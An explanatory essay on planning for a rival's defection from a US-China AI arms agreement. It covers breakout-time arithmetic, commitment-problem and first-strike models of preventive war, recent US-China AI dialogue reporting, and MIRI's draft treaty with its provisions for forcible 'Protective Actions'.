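# Preparing for a Rival to Break an AI Arms Agreement: Offensive Options and the Risk of Preemption

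## What treaty defection means, and where AI agreements stand

Treaty defection occurs when a party to an agreement breaks it. Governments that limit a weapon by treaty have to plan for defection, because no court or police force can make a great power keep its word. During the Cold War, those weapons were mostly nuclear. The same problem now comes up in proposals for the United States and China to limit the most powerful AI systems.

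Suppose two states, one ahead in AI and the other behind, agree to cap the size of their training runs. The leader signs because it fears a reckless race, and the follower signs because the cap keeps the leader from pulling further ahead. Some years later the follower has caught up, with as many chips and equally good engineers, and it now gains much less from staying in. Theorists call this a commitment problem because the follower could never credibly promise to keep the bargain once it had both the power and the incentive to break it. The former leader has to decide what to have ready for when the follower leaves: bombers, malware, a reserve of chips or only a diplomatic protest.

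The follower could cheat in secret by training a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons for years after it signed the 1972 convention banning them. The follower could also violate the cap openly or withdraw lawfully. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and an AI treaty might well have a similar clause. Lawful withdrawal still counts as defection when a state leaves in order to do what the agreement forbade. A notice period gives the other side some months of warning, while a secret training run may give it none.

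Parity means rough equality with the former leader in the capability that the agreement limits. Breakout is a rapid move from permitted activity to a forbidden capability, and breakout time is how long that move takes, counted from the defector's first forbidden step. Engineers measure training compute, the arithmetic used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Suppose a hypothetical agreement caps training at 10^26 FLOP, and the follower owns 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second but run at 40% of that speed in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the cap, would then take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. With a million chips it would take 29 days. A cap on training therefore does little to lengthen breakout time if each side may keep accumulating chips for its ordinary computing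 industry.

An offensive option is a prepared means of damaging a rival's forces, data centres, chip supply or power supply, such as a missile plan or malware already inside a substation. Planners call an option counterforce if it targets the rival's weapons and command systems and spares its cities. A hedge is a permitted capability that a state keeps in reserve in case the agreement fails, such as spare chips or a research team that could restart work quickly. From outside, a hedge can look like preparation for breakout.

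A state attacks preemptively when it believes its rival is about to attack. It attacks preventively when no attack is imminent but it wants to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. Much writing on AI blurs this distinction by calling any early strike "preemptive". Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre to keep a rival from reaching superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) is also preventive, even if the training run is only a week from finishing.

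If the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so, the loser would have no later chance to defend itself. This is a serious argument for prevention, but prevention would still differ from preemption because it rests on a forecast of what the rival's AI will be able to do and how the rival will use it. Both parts of that forecast could be wrong.

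Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss worries that advanced AI might take away an adversary's ability to strike back, either by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by running a leak-proof missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could thwart such systems even if a superintelligence built them. Fearon may be right, but they point out that an unjustified fear of a first strike can still make a government quick to attack.

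### What an agreement could limit, and why parity is hard to count

An AI agreement could limit training compute, chips, research or deployment. Training compute is the easiest to monitor, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what nuclear arms control can teach AI negotiators. A large run needs thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of power and a physical site. Daley works through a model agreement between the US and China in which each side must declare any training run above a set amount of compute in advance and allow it to be monitored. This fairly modest agreement would warn each side of what the other was building but leave both free to build it.

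A limit on chips would restrict how many a state may own or make, which would directly lengthen breakout time. A limit on research would forbid certain lines of work, but it would be much harder to police because developing an idea doesn't require a large, detectable power supply. A limit on deployment would let a state train a model but restrict how it uses it, for instance in nuclear command. A state could break this limit quickly because it would already have the forbidden capability.

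Governments fear what the AI can do, which none of these quantities measures directly. Daley accepts compute only as a near-term proxy. Better algorithms can produce a forbidden capability from a permitted training run. Reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computing at the time of use, without a new training run. A state could also spread one run across several firms or countries, so that no single site crosses the threshold. If the engineers in the invented example found a way to halve the compute needed for a given capability, a lawful run of 10^26 FLOP would achieve what previously took 2 × 10^26. A state could therefore reach or exceed parity while fully complying with the treaty.

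Nuclear warheads are easier to count than AI capabilities. The New START treaty between the US and Russia capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 a side, and although warheads differ, both governments could agree on what one was. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and the tests that researchers use to assess it are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing. They expect rivals to reach different conclusions about how AI shifts the balance of power, so both sides might enter a war believing they had a good chance of winning. The same computing cluster can also be used for business, science, intelligence and military work, so counting clusters does not show how much military power a state has. A lead in AI may also not last as a lead in missiles did. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. If so, the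 follower in the opening case might be able to catch up by stealing a file.

AI and nuclear agreements also differ in the motive for restraint. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. Daley argues that leaders may have no comparable reason for restraint if they think the winner of an AI race could keep a monopoly. A side that expects to win would not want to give the other side even a warning.

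### How far apart the United States and China are

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that the US was "obviously" ahead, and President Donald Trump said that it was leading "by a lot" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Trump put China second and suggested that no other country was close.

One of the competitors makes these claims without explaining how it reached them. A general lead in AI could mean better models, more chips or more computing power, and a lead in chips need not bring an equal lead in models. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Washington allows some chip sales to China under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processors. Chinese firms can also try to rent computing power abroad. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global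 Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which suggests that this route matters. Bessent also called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for any AI-based attack that Americans see, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China is too far behind to worry about.

A usable estimate of the gap between American and Chinese AI would have to be based on a specific measure, such as the number of months a Chinese model takes to match an American model's test score, the compute in each side's largest training run, or each side's stock of advanced chips. These measures could give quite different results at the same time. Test scores also cover only the models outsiders can access, and a state preparing to defect would have good reason to keep its best model private. A planner who waits for an agreed measure of parity before preparing for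 defection may start too late.

### The US-China dialogue

The two governments have no known binding agreement that limits AI development. They have a dialogue, a planned channel for reporting incidents, and a spoken understanding about military AI.

The dialogue grew out of trade talks. In September 2026, days before Xi Jinping's summit with Trump in Washington, negotiators held exchanges that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called "candid, in-depth and constructive". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the announcements that both governments then made. On 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for SI incidents, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council confirmed the same arrangements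 a day later, but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November 2026".

"Super intelligence" in the American text is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not refer to superintelligence in the technical sense. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new wording. The Chinese version keeps "AI". This difference is harmless in a communiqué, but using two names for the regulated object in a treaty could lead to disputes about what the limits cover.

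On 28 September, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the US-China AI dialogue would suffice as a framework for global AI governance. Guo said China was willing to keep up exchanges with the US but wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 8 October, his colleague Mao Ning gave no date for the dialogue's first meeting and referred the question to the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

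In November, preparations for the next round coincided with new friction. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November, the day of the new American chip rules, Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive blocs in AI when asked about a US agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

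Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, and the two governments described the AI part of the meeting differently. In the Chinese account, which Global Times took from Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's account named no specific limits on military systems. It also cited a narrower agreement from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use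 nuclear weapons. So only American officials' statements support the stronger version of the Shenzhen understanding. That same week, Trump declared that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The leaders discussed AI on 19 November, but five days later Gilad Abiri still expected the next dialogue that month, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece for the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, says the two sides had set it for 27 November. The report counts the September talks, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, as the first round. By 28 November, no public account or result of the second round had come to light.

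Even a successful round would leave both countries far from the opening case. A dialogue obliges them only to talk. An incident channel could help if AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure and each government had to work out whether it was under deliberate attack. But its value depends on what counts as an "incident" and who sits at each end, as the investor Stephen Wu told AFP in remarks carried by The Straits Times. The understanding on military AI concerns how states use AI and leaves them free to develop it. Neither side has explained how it would work, so it would be hard to show that anyone had broken it.

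A binding limit needs a defined quantity, a way to check it and agreed consequences for a breach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Nobody has defected from such a treaty, so the evidence on how to plan for defection comes from nuclear history, formal models, draft agreements and simulations.

People who study the problem disagree about what to prepare. Some want the agreement itself to authorise its members to destroy a defector's data centres by force if milder penalties fail. Supporters of MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) want states to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. More cautious people would keep lawful capabilities in reserve in case the agreement breaks down, but would not plan strikes. Others would avoid deep limits because they think that the more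 the parties give up, the more each stands to gain by rearming first.

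## Why a rival's catching up can lead to defection or attack

Once the follower has caught up, it may leave the agreement or demand better terms for staying. The leader can foresee this when it signs, so it has a reason to act early, either by attacking while it is still ahead or by leaving the agreement first. Political scientists call the follower the rising state and the leader the declining state, even if both are growing stronger.

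War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that knew how a war would end would be better off dividing the disputed goods as the war would have, without fighting. James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational governments fail to do this for two main reasons. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve while they bargain, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain. The second reason, called the commitment problem, can cause a war even if each government understands the other perfectly.

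*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that any guarantee from a rising state would be worthless once that state was dominant, so the declining state may fight while it still can. It may fight even if it never expects the rival to attack, because in Fearon's account it fears the peace that a stronger rival could dictate.

Fearon's example was Germany in 1914. German leaders watched Russian military power grow and worried about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia could have promised to hold back there, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia had become stronger. Fearon thought this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he didn't think it caused the war alone, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

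Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in coups, civil wars and wars between states. In each case, two sides divide a stream of benefits but cannot commit to future divisions. Either side can use force to secure an expected share, but force destroys some of the benefits. The share each side could secure depends on their relative power. If the balance of power shifts far and fast enough, the side about to weaken uses force first.

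An AI agreement could fit this description. The declining state might secure its share by bombing data centres, or by quitting the agreement and using its remaining lead to train a forbidden model. Powell did not write about AI, and treating withdrawal as a use of force stretches his model, but the state would have the same motive of using an advantage before losing it.

### When no bargain can prevent war

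A short calculation shows how large the change in power has to be. Let the prize be everything the two states will ever divide, with a total value of 1. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, and one next period with probability p′. A gain next period is worth d times the same gain today (90% as much if d = 0.9), so the current period accounts for 1 − d of the prize and all later periods together account for d. War does damage worth a share c1 of the prize to the declining state and c2 to the rising state, and the winner keeps the prize for good.

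If the declining state fights now, it can expect p − c1. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most all of the current period's benefits, worth 1 − d. From the next period on, the rising state could get 1 − p′ − c2 by fighting, so it will never settle for less than that. The most it can credibly leave to the declining state is the remainder, p′ + c2, which is worth d(p′ + c2) today. The declining state therefore prefers war to any bargain if

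p − c1 > (1 − d) + d(p′ + c2)

which rearranges to

d(p − p′) > (1 − d)(1 − p) + c1 + d·c2

The left side is the declining state's loss of power, weighted by how much it cares about the future. The right side is the compensation available under peace, which comes mostly from the costs of war that both states avoid.

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails if the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus that peace creates. This becomes the inequality above if the total prize is 1 and the costs are shares of it. Powell measures the cost of war as the fraction of the prize it destroys. For very patient states, he finds that war follows if the shift, multiplied by the fraction that survives, exceeds the fraction destroyed. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, war follows if the declining state's chance of winning would fall by more than 25 percentage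 points.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the declining state has a 70% chance of winning today, d is 0.9 and war would cost each side a tenth of the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.6 to the declining state. If it expects the rival to reach parity and stop there (p′ = 0.5), the left side of the inequality is 0.18 and the right side is 0.22, so a peaceful bargain is possible. That bargain could be worth as much as 0.64 to the declining state.

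If the declining state expects the rival to reach parity and then break out (p′ = 0.3), the left side rises to 0.36 while the right side stays at 0.22. The best the rival can promise is now worth only 0.46, so the declining state fights. It would have accepted parity alone, so an agreement that froze both states at parity would keep the peace here if both believed it would last.

The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. If the same fall from 0.7 to 0.3 took four equal steps instead of one, the rising state could hand over all of the current benefits in each period of the decline. The declining state could expect up to about 0.606 from peace, slightly more than the 0.6 from fighting. This is an argument for limits that lengthen breakout time, even if they can't prevent breakout.

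### Nuclear weapons and decisive advantage

War between nuclear powers would cause far greater losses. If each side would lose 0.3 of the prize by fighting, war now is worth only 0.4 to the declining state, and the right side of the inequality rises to 0.60. A bargain can then prevent war unless the declining state expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.7 to about 0.03. Ordinary gains in a rival's economic or military strength rarely cause so large a fall, but a decisive strategic advantage would. A government that believes its rival will gain such an advantage may therefore consider a war that it would otherwise reject.

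The 0.03 figure may be too demanding, because it assumes that war would still cost the rising state 0.3 after it had pulled ahead. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a decisive advantage would require the winner to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level. If the winner could later fight at no cost to itself, it would have no reason to concede anything to the loser to avoid war. The right side of the inequality then falls to 0.33, and a drop to a one-third chance of winning is enough. Better missile defences could therefore alarm a rival as much as better weapons.

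Patell and Guest reverse the opening case and ask what happens if the United States pulls far ahead in AI. Its rivals would then be the declining states, and the US would be unable to make a credible promise. They doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, but point out that a rival might act simply because it believes the US could gain one. They add that a government's aims can change, which the calculation leaves out. A rival that trusted today's leaders might still worry about their successors, or about how great power would change the current ones. They propose that the US demonstrate restraint, a form of preparation that doesn't require a strike.

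### What the calculation leaves out

States might fail to reach a peaceful bargain even when one is possible, because the inequality is based on the most generous promise the rising state could keep. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes every demand and asks for as much as the other will concede without fighting. With costs of 0.1 each and a fall to parity, the declining state would then get only 0.4 from the next period onward. Waiting would be worth 0.46 and fighting 0.6, so a fall to parity would be enough to make it fight.

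Higher costs of war don't help in that version. With costs of 0.3 each, waiting at parity is worth only 0.28, compared with 0.4 for fighting now, because the rising state can also exploit its rival's greater fear of war. Nuclear weapons therefore make a bargain possible over a much wider range of power shifts, but the states still have to agree on how to divide the benefits of avoiding war. An agreement that kept the stronger party from claiming all of those benefits after parity would be very valuable to the weaker one, if it could trust the promise.

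Powell's basic model treats each state as a single actor with one set of interests. He drops this assumption in an example with two domestic factions, where the faction in power expects a victory to help it keep power. That faction may choose war even though each state as a whole could do better by settling. A president facing an election could have a similar reason to attack a rival's AI programme.

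A concession can also be dangerous because it shifts power to the rival. Powell discusses territory such as the Golan Heights, which gives the army holding it an advantage in the next war. A licence to buy more chips may similarly settle one dispute but strengthen the buyer for the next. Fearon found that two states can avoid war through a series of small concessions if power changes smoothly with each one. Powell agrees, but shows that a single concession can still lead to war if it shifts power enough. By that reasoning, small, regular chip sales would be safer than one large transfer that gave the rival the forbidden capability at once.

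Some people regard superintelligence as a prize that states can't share. Powell argues that an indivisible prize wouldn't make war rational by itself. If only one state can have the prize, both would do better to draw lots with the same odds that war would give them, because a lottery destroys nothing. But the loser would have no reason to respect the draw, so the underlying obstacle is still the commitment problem.

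These calculations also assume that war ends the rivalry and gives the winner the whole prize. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that existing models of the commitment problem are incomplete because they don't explain how fighting could resolve the problem unless one side destroys the other. This matters for AI because bombing several data centres would probably delay a large country's programme but leave the country intact and angrier. If the delay is short, p overstates what the attacker can gain, and the case for attacking is weaker than the inequality suggests.

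The inequality also ignores the cost of keeping the peace. Powell points out that a state might prefer one expensive war to paying for deterrence forever. President Eisenhower appears to have weighed this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state about the burden of keeping forces ready to answer a Soviet attack instantly. A government that had to keep a large AI reserve ready in case its rival defected could face the same temptation on a smaller scale.

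### The fear of an attack by the other side

A declining state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Two states of equal and steady strength can also go to war if striking first gives a large advantage. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives the other side the chance to strike first. Suppose either state has a 65% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 35% chance if it is attacked first, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. The 30-point gap then exceeds the 25-point limit above which very patient states cannot rely on any peaceful settlement.

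Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow as each side worried about the other's fear, even if both calculated rationally and understood their predicament. The invented payoffs below show how it could. Each entry is the result for the state choosing the row.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −100 |
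| Strike | −20 | −60 |

Both states do best if both wait. But if a state thinks its rival will strike with probability q, its expected payoff is −20 − 40q from striking and −100q from waiting, so striking is better once q exceeds one third. A government could therefore start a war it didn't want even though it thought its rival probably wouldn't have struck.

Fears of attack can compound. Suppose each state sees a 20% chance that the other will strike because of a false alarm or a rogue commander. Each would strike first only if the risk exceeded one third, so both wait. But suppose each also thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is more nervous and would strike at a risk of only 15%. A nervous rival would strike, since the risk is already 20%. The total chance of an attack rises to 44% (20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%), which is above one third, so the calm state now prefers to strike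 as well.

The danger depends heavily on how much a state loses if its rival strikes first. If the state protects enough of its forces to cut that loss from 100 to 65, striking first is the better choice only when q exceeds 0.8. A calm state would then no longer go to war out of fear of the nervous neighbour in the previous paragraph.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". His table was slightly simpler, as it gave a striker the same result whether or not the other side struck too. He used the critical risk to compare American weapons. Submarines raised the Soviet critical risk because they could survive an attack without greatly improving America's ability to launch one. Unprotected missiles at fixed sites in Europe lowered it because they would hurt the Soviet Union badly if America fired first, but Soviet forces could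 easily destroy them by striking early. With a low enough critical risk, even an ambiguous warning could make a Soviet strike look sensible.

For AI, protected copies of a model and spare computing sites might serve the same purpose as the submarines. Malware that works only until the rival finds it looks more like the missiles in Europe, since its owner has a reason to use it early. The comparison is limited because losing a data centre is not like losing the means to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Schelling also applied this reasoning to disarmament, where the remaining forces might be too few to survive a first strike.

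Ellsberg made only a modest claim for his table, calling it "a machine for asking useful questions". Nobody can measure its payoffs precisely, and its two options, striking and waiting, leave out others such as a telephone call, a partial mobilisation or a limited response. Fearon doubted that fear of a first strike often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thought first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. That claim is more modest than Schelling's spiral and fits 1914 better.

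### Racing to deploy first

A state can also move first without attacking anyone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform all human cognitive tasks. "Preemption" here means deploying before the rival does. Tan argues that two rational states could both rush to deploy AGI even if each expected to suffer more harm than good from it, and that the size of the possible disaster would not deter them.

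The state that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the system does what its makers intended and produces a value V, of which the other state gets a share S. With probability 1 − π it causes a disaster that costs each state D. The two expected payoffs are

first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

the other state: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. Tan sets S close to zero, assuming that the winner will dominate the loser in every field.

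Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.8 and the loser gets nothing. Going first then beats going second whenever V is above 12.5, however large the disaster. If D is 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If V is 30, the first state expects to lose 6 and the second expects to lose 20, so each tries to be first. If D is 1,000, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5.

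Tan's algebra is correct, but it depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys anyway, at the same moment and with an equally unsafe system. Suppose instead that when one state waits, the other deploys with probability r, and that otherwise neither deploys and both get zero. Waiting now carries an expected loss of r(1 − π)D, which no longer cancels out. With V at 30 and D at 100, a state should deploy only if it thinks r is above 0.3. With D at 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.93. A bigger disaster therefore does restrain the states as long as each sees some chance that the other will wait.

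Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. Waiting preserves the peace in a nuclear standoff, so Tan gives waiting a payoff of about zero, and the cost of war then deters a first strike. Tan also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas once a race is under way each state assumes the other will accelerate. Some governments may believe this, but the main purpose of an agreement is to change such beliefs, so Tan's model can't show that an agreement would fail.

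The assumption of equal safety also matters. If a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, a disaster that does 100 units of harm adds 10 units to the benefit of going first. A disaster that does 1,000 units of harm adds 100. People who fear a catastrophe and distrust their rival could therefore be the most eager to race. A state that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to let it go first.

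Tan proposes sharing the prize as one remedy. In the example with D at 100, promising the loser 40% of the value would remove the incentive to deploy too early. But the winner would have to keep that promise after gaining overwhelming power, and Fearon and Powell say nobody can trust that kind of promise, so prize-sharing would need some arrangement that the winner couldn't undo.

Tan expects monitoring to help for a while, because a state that can see its rival is years from deployment can spend longer on safety. Near the end, though, a lagging state that sees its rival about to succeed may rush to deploy whatever it has. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing, but the lagging state would then have to trust the winner to share, which is difficult, just as it is deciding whether to rush.

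### Uncertainty about a rival's progress

The simplest models of preventive war assume that both states know how far power will shift. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro changed this assumption in 2014. They argued that most large, rapid shifts come from deliberate military investment, such as a nuclear weapons programme, rather than from economic growth. If the other state can see the investment, it can threaten to attack, which should deter the investment and keep the peace even though the shift would have been large enough to justify war.

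If the other state can't see the investment, a government may try to finish the weapon before anyone notices. The other state knows this and may attack on ambiguous evidence. Debs and Monteiro illustrated this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They also found that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to fall on a state that isn't arming. The threat of an effective attack deters most states from starting secret programmes, so a larger share of the remaining suspects are innocent.

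A large training run is also a deliberate investment, and a government could hide one among the ordinary work of its computing industry. On this argument, being able to detect cheating would both expose a defector and protect a compliant state from being attacked on suspicion. The theory still assumes that the threat to attack is believable, which is harder to accept if the suspect has nuclear weapons.

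Uncertainty can also reduce the danger when it lowers the loss a rival government expects from waiting. Patell and Guest list several doubts that might hold back a worried rival. It might not be sure that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that America is on course to get one, or that America would use it to threaten another country's survival.

The earlier example shows roughly how much these doubts matter. Suppose the declining state has a 70% chance of winning now and war would cost each side 0.3. It thinks the rival's project will end either in parity or in an advantage so complete that the rival can take everything at no cost. If the rising state offers the most it can credibly promise, the declining state fights only if it puts the chance of a complete advantage above about 58%. If war would cost each side only 0.1, that threshold falls to about 7%. By making war more costly,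 nuclear weapons therefore make the declining state much more willing to wait, provided that its government is as calm as the one in the example. Analysts disagree on how likely real governments are to go to war on such an estimate, and Patell and Guest place Burdette and colleagues, who studied preventive attack for RAND, at the sceptical end.

Better information doesn't always help keep the peace. Powell points to Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became increasingly sure that they could not satisfy him, and this made war more likely. A convincing test result could have a similar effect in an AI race. If it raised the nuclear-armed state's estimate of the chance that its rival would gain a complete advantage from 40% to 70%, the state in the example would fight instead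 of waiting.

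## Enforcing an AI agreement by force

Most treaties rely on penalties that follow a violation, such as sanctions. Such penalties are useful only if the other states can still impose them. A forbidden AI system might kill everyone or give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and either outcome would leave nobody able to punish the violator. Some people therefore want an AI agreement to authorise its members to stop a violation before it succeeds, by force if necessary.

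Suppose a successful violation is worth V to the violator, which suffers a penalty P only if it fails, because success puts it beyond punishment. If the chance of success is s, the violator expects to gain whenever sV is greater than (1 − s)P. With a 90% chance of success, the penalty would have to be more than nine times V to deter it. If the other members could cut that chance to 10% by intervening early, a penalty of just over a ninth of V would be enough. This applies only to governments that expect to benefit from superintelligence, since a government that expected it to kill its own people would have no reason to build it.

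### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons in 1946. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, called for an international authority that would own or manage all nuclear activity dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. Punishment would be certain for any state that built a bomb, seized one of the authority's plants or obstructed its work.

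Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself. Baruch wanted to take the veto away from any member that broke the atomic agreement. A majority of the Council could then have voted for war against the Soviet Union.

The US would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its existing ones only after the control system, including punishments, was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the US still had bombs. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and each government would punish violators under its own laws. He refused to give up the veto. Soviet officials also objected to letting an authority in which America's friends would have a majority control part of their economy.

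Joseph Stalin had already started his own bomb programme and may have been unwilling to stop it on any terms, but the punishment clause still made agreement harder. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the American study that Baruch built on, thought the clause added nothing, because the only way to punish a great power was to go to war with it. His study had relied on warning instead. If a state seized the authority's plants on its own soil, the others would know and could arm themselves using the plants on their own soil. The Commission backed Baruch's approach in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

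### What MIRI's draft would forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, has worked out the most detailed version of this position for AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. That November, MIRI's governance team published a revised text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025).

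They want a coalition led by the US and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good reputation even though India, Pakistan and Israel got the bomb without joining and North Korea got it after leaving. They think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so an AI agreement would have to work without even one such failure.

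The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is a low limit, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Nobody could recall those that companies had released openly, but governments could still forbid large changes to them.

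A new run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission, and a technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run allowed under the agreement could match DeepSeek's V3 after about a year.

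Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and place it in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24. Private companies could still own the chips. Each government would update its register of clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

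Bringing the chips together would make them easier to disable as well as to watch. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a state that expects to lose its chips has less reason to cheat. But concentrating the chips would also give each superpower a list of the other's most valuable targets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout time might be too short if the chips survive, and that scrapping them along with the factories could extend it to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

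### From suspicion to attack

Suppose American analysts suspect that a factory in western China hides a data centre. Under the draft's dispute procedure, the United States would notify China, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation was unconvincing, the United States could ask the agreement's Executive Council for a "challenge inspection". China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval, though no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require China to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

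Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A state could take them against members or non-members if it had "credible evidence" that the target was breaking, or about to break, the agreement's limits in order to develop superintelligence. The actions would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the state would first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to limit harm to civilians where practical, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

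The draft's definitions make this standard of evidence easier to meet, because any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. The attacker would not have to prove a motive. Evidence of an unauthorised run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough, even if the engineers were only trying to build a better translation program.

At the start of the action, or as soon as security allowed, the attacker would publicly explain its purpose, identify the facilities under attack, and promise to stop once the target met stated conditions. The action would end if the coalition certified that the forbidden work had ceased, if the target gave up or destroyed the relevant chips, or if the attacker decided that the threat had passed. All members would promise in advance not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or an act of aggression,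 and not to retaliate. The council would review each action for compliance.

### How the drafts differ

The book's treaty and the November report have the same training limits, almost the same text on Protective Actions and the same rules on withdrawal. They differ mainly in who is in charge.

| | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The US and China at first |
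| Most council decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Challenge inspections | Majority vote | Consensus |
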